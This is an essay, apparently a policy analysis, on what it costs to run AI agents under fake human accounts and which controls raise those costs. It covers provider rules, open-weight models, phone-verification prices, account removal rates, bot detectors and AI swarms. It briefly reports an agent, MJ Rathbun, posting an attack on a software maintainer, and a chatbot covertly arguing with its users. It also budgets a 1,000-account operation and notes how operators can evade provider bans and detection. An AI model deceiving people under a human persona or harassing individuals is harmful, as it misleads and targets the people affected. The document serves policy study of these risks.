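Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids many things that the law allows. Customers may not run fake personas or "bots that claim to be human". They may not use Claude to send spam, shame or harass individuals, or get around other platforms' terms. An agent that communicates directly with the public must disclose that it is AI, and the customer is responsible for whatever the agent does through a browser or other tool.

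The agent that argues about films under a human name is lawful in California, and a hobbyist in the EU can probably run it unlabelled, but it would break Anthropic's rules if it ran on Claude. A post like MJ Rathbun's attack on a matplotlib maintainer would arguably break them too. The disclosure rule fits chats better than forums, because Anthropic asks for a notice at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, and a forum thread has no chat session or product interface.

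A provider can also act quickly. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to reserve the right to suspend customers if it learned of a violation, and now it only has to suspect one. It needs no court order and doesn't have to know the operator's legal name. However, customers can lose access over a mistaken suspicion. Anthropic also forbids banned customers from returning under another account, but it has to recognise them to enforce this.

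On 4 April 2026, Anthropic took its best-known step against OpenClaw agents, for reasons unrelated to what they posted. It stopped letting people run OpenClaw on an ordinary Claude subscription and began charging them separately for that usage. "These tools put an outsized strain on our systems," the company explained, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that some operators faced costs up to 50 times higher, and that OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Operators could still use Claude if they paid the new charges. But the change showed that one company can raise the running costs of thousands of agents in a day, and it gave their operators a reason to try open-weight models, whose price no single company controls.

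### What changes when an operator downloads the model

When operators run a model on their own computers, no provider is there to enforce terms of use. AISI, writing mainly about hacking, says that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails, typically by training it further. The White House's voluntary scheme for checking frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones in August, when The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described it.

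The largest open-weight models, however, are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take 1,400 gigabytes of memory, and the biggest consumer graphics cards have about 32. Most individuals will have to use it through a hosting company, which has its own terms and can close their accounts. But several companies can host the same model, so an operator banned by one can move to another without changing the agent.

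### How far open-weight models trail

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* estimates longer lags for some skills, including six to seven months for hacking (October 2026) and about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs (September 2026). AISI estimates the lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

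Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private figure is probably the better guide, since a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

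A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the best closed model is today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

For an agent that writes forum comments, having a good enough model matters more than having the best one. The University of Zurich's team relied partly on GPT-4o in its Reddit experiment. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, while Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scores 145. At half a byte each, those parameters would take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. The index doesn't measure persuasion, but a model so far ahead can presumably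 write a forum comment at least as well. This fits Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer card match the frontier within a year.

Small models may be less dependable for long unattended jobs. A commenter under *How far behind are open models* who programs with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model says that it "forces tight supervision" but still automates a lot of boring work. That's one person's experience, but it suggests that a model run at home is better suited to arguing about films than to repairing scientific software for a week.

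### What an account costs

Many platforms check a new account by texting a code to a phone number. People can pay to use someone else's number to receive one code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked daily prices in this market for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

The price of a verification depends heavily on the country. In the year to July 2025, it averaged $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. The global average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

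The team argues that tighter SIM rules could deter manipulation, and they probably would if most countries adopted them. One country's rules have less effect, because someone can register a Facebook account in one country and use it to post about another. Telegram and WhatsApp tie accounts to visible phone numbers, so buyers on those platforms often need a local number. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

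When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they got a working account 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer had to pay $0.26 for every attempt, including failed ones, each working account would cost an average of $1.24 at the lower success rate.

Operators also have to replace accounts that platforms remove. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a team at a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga bought fake likes, comments and followers on seven platforms in autumn 2025. The team identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered them and checked five weeks later how many were gone. The last column of the table below converts these results into monthly replacements, assuming that a platform removes accounts at a steady rate and the operator replaces each one at once. If a share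 *s* disappears in 35 days, the operator needs −(30/35) × ln(1 − *s*) replacements per account in a 30-day month.

| Platform | Removed after five weeks | Implied replacements per account per month |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 2.76 |
| X | 82% | 1.47 |
| YouTube | 55% | 0.68 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0.68 |
| Facebook | 39% | 0.42 |
| Instagram | 22% | 0.21 |
| TikTok | 4% | 0.03 |

The average of 50% was a big improvement on 13% in 2024. But these accounts sold engagement in bulk, and an agent that posts one thoughtful comment a day might last much longer. When the team reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them.

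### The monthly bill

A rough formula for the cost of running agents is:

*monthly cost = tokens × price per token + platform fees + (account cost × replacements per month)*

A token is a unit of text that a model processes, usually a short word or part of one. The examples below apply the formula to one busy hobby agent and to a group of 1,000 quiet accounts, each posting about as often as the Zurich accounts that Reddit failed to detect.

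| Input | One hobby agent | 1,000 accounts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Wakes every 30 minutes | Each posts once a day | OpenClaw's default; assumption |
| Tokens each time | 20,000 | 50,000, to read a thread and compare several drafts | Assumption |
| Tokens per month | 28.8 million | 1.5 billion | Calculated |
| Platform fees | None | None | Assumes use of the ordinary website |
| Cost of an account | $0.26 | $0.26 | Average US verification price |
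| Replacements per month | 1.47 | 1,470 | X's removal rate, assumed to apply to agents |

Token prices vary a lot, so the next table uses three assumed prices per million tokens: $3 for a leading hosted model, $0.30 for a hosted open-weight model, and $0.10 for a model on the operator's own graphics card. The last price covers only electricity, assuming the card draws 300 watts, takes two minutes to process 20,000 tokens, and runs on power at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

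| Where the model runs | Hobby agent: model | Hobby agent: total | 1,000 accounts: model | 1,000 accounts: total | Accounts' share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading hosted model | $86.40 | $86.78 | $4,500 | $4,882 | 8% |
| Hosted open-weight model | $8.64 | $9.02 | $450 | $832 | 46% |
| Operator's own hardware | $2.88 | $3.26 | $150 | $532 | 72% |

The token counts are the least certain figures in the table. In the week-long Moltbook experiment by Wilson and colleagues, an agent's session could reach 200,000 tokens of context before OpenClaw condensed it. An agent that sent a nearly full context to the model each time it woke would use about ten times as many tokens as assumed in the table. It would cost about $864 a month with the leading hosted model, or about $29 a month with an open-weight model run at home.

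The totals leave out the operator's time, the first batch of 1,000 accounts ($260) and the hardware. At the assumed speed, the 1,000 accounts would need three or four graphics cards running around the clock, which a small business and some hobbyists could easily afford.

Switching a single hobby agent from a hosted model to a home model saves around $84 a month. Plenty of people spend more than that on a hobby, so the price of hosted models would not have kept all of them out. The more important change for an individual is that no model provider can cut the agent off. For someone with 1,000 accounts, the saving is large enough that a different part of the operation becomes the largest expense.

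### Which costs each control can raise

| Part of the formula | Controls that raise it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens × price | Providers' prices, limits and bans | The operator can switch to an open-weight model |
| Platform fees | API prices | The operator can use the ordinary website |
| Cost of an account | Phone checks, SIM rules, personhood credentials | Prices differ by country, and people can lend or rent out credentials |
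| Replacements | Detection, moderation and bans | Quiet accounts are hard to find |

Suppose the person with 1,000 accounts already runs a model at home for $532 a month. X's API fees for one plain post a day from each account would add $450, if the operator paid them. If every account needed a phone verification at the Japanese price, verifying the replacement accounts alone would cost about $7,250. Making accounts more expensive therefore has much more effect than anything a model provider could do, because the operator isn't a provider's customer.

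None of this would stop the hobbyist, who would pay only $7.25 a month for replacements even at the Japanese price.

The formula leaves out disclosure laws, which would add an expected cost equal to the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. At California's maximum of $2,500 per violation and an assumed one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught each month, that cost is $2.50 a month, a little less than the hobbyist pays for electricity.

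### Reputation and reach

As the cost of the model approaches zero, an operator can generate practically unlimited text. Accounts to post it from, a credible reputation, and an audience are harder to get.

A platform can make reputation expensive by making new accounts wait before they can vote or start threads. Suppose a forum sets the wait at 90 days. If it removed fake accounts as fast as X did in the Riga experiment, only about 12 in 1,000 would last that long, and each survivor would have cost about $21 in verifications instead of $0.26. At TikTok's removal rate, about 900 would survive, so the wait would add little to the cost. An agent can also spend the wait posting harmless comments to build a reputation, and the Zurich accounts earned karma easily.

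Reach seems to be the scarcest of all. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's data on 49 networks of deceptive accounts. These reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, but three networks accounted for over 70% of everyone reached on Facebook and Instagram. Those three owed much of their success to real users who reshared their posts. One network, run from Kosovo, had only six fake user accounts and a hijacked comedy page, yet users unconnected to it reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times. Another thousand accounts wouldn't necessarily have helped the networks whose posts nobody reshared.

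Operators can buy views, but those views may bring little engagement. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on adverts from purchased accounts and received 206,234 views but only 200 likes, so people evidently scrolled past. An agent that replies in an existing discussion has an advantage because its readers are already interested in the subject.

### Detecting accounts that a model runs

Most of the ways to make accounts scarce depend on finding the fake ones. In laboratory tests, software can do this very well.

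A website can detect an agent on its ordinary pages from the agent's behaviour. For *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) set up a website where people and seven AI browsing agents booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. A classifier trained on these features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines behaviour with the timing of requests and details of the network connection, and reports 100% accuracy in distinguishing six agent programs from people and conventional crawlers.

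Both tests ran on the researchers' own websites with a handful of programs. Operators can modify open-source harnesses, so a perfect score against six of them probably won't last. To use these methods, a platform would also have to record how all its human visitors type and move the mouse.

Another approach is to examine an account's history. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks at profiles, at whether the posts resemble AI writing, and at the order in which an account posts, reposts and replies. The detector writes that order as a string of letters and compresses it with ordinary file-compression software. Repetitive strings shrink more, which suggests that a program runs the account. The detector correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in a collection from 2023 and 97.50% in a simulated one from 2024.

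Even with an error rate of 1.5%, most alarms would be false on a site where bots are rare. The accounts in the 2023 collection also used much weaker models than people can now run at home. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) treats it as an open question how results like these carry over to real platforms, where bots change over time and try to avoid detection.

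People are considerably worse than software at detecting social bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots, which had learned by trial and error to spread a message without getting suspended. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part and reported accounts they suspected. Their F1 score, which combines the share of their reports that were correct with the share of the bots they found, was about 0.45 out of a possible 1.

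Combining people's reports with the software's predictions worked better than using either alone, which supports Reddit's decision to count user reports as one signal among several. The bots chose when to post, follow and like, and how positive to be, but they weren't language-model agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would spot an agent that can hold a conversation.

### The warning about AI swarms

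The strongest warning about cheap agents comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), who argue that groups of AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, is a preprint of an article that *Science* published in 2026. A reader who would dismiss one stranger's opinion may take it more seriously when thirty apparently unconnected people share it.

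*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on this work and more precisely defines a swarm as a group of agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to the responses they get, and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. This definition excludes a botnet that posts the same slogan from 1,000 accounts and a human team that uses a chatbot to write its posts.

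The cost estimates above suggest that money wouldn't prevent this. A swarm on private hardware would also avoid the model provider, the only party that could see all its agents at once. Each platform would see only some quiet accounts with different interests and writing styles. There are early signs of this shift. An analysis included in a report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describes newer fake accounts that join existing conversations with AI-generated text and pictures, whereas older ones mostly posted spam in bulk.

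Cheap text has also arguably changed less than people feared, partly because text was already cheap. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 fake comments, so language models mostly made them better written. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that buyers still use such services mainly for cryptocurrency scams and commercial promotion, although political uses are growing. Among Facebook users who saw any material from the deceptive networks of 2020, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed in the weeks before the election. Even long exposure may not persuade people, since a chatbot that covertly argued with its users for eight weeks barely changed their views.

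This is decent evidence about the past but much weaker evidence about swarms. Appel and colleagues' data predate language-model agents and include only networks that Meta caught. Those networks also depended on real people to spread their posts, and a swarm that adapts to its audience might get better at persuading people to share its posts. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the ultimate impact of swarms "is not predetermined".

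The sceptics' evidence is also mostly about national politics, where a campaign has to reach millions of people to make a difference. But thirty agents could outnumber the regulars on a small forum. MJ Rathbun hardly needed an audience, because it wrote about one person and posted the link where he would see it.
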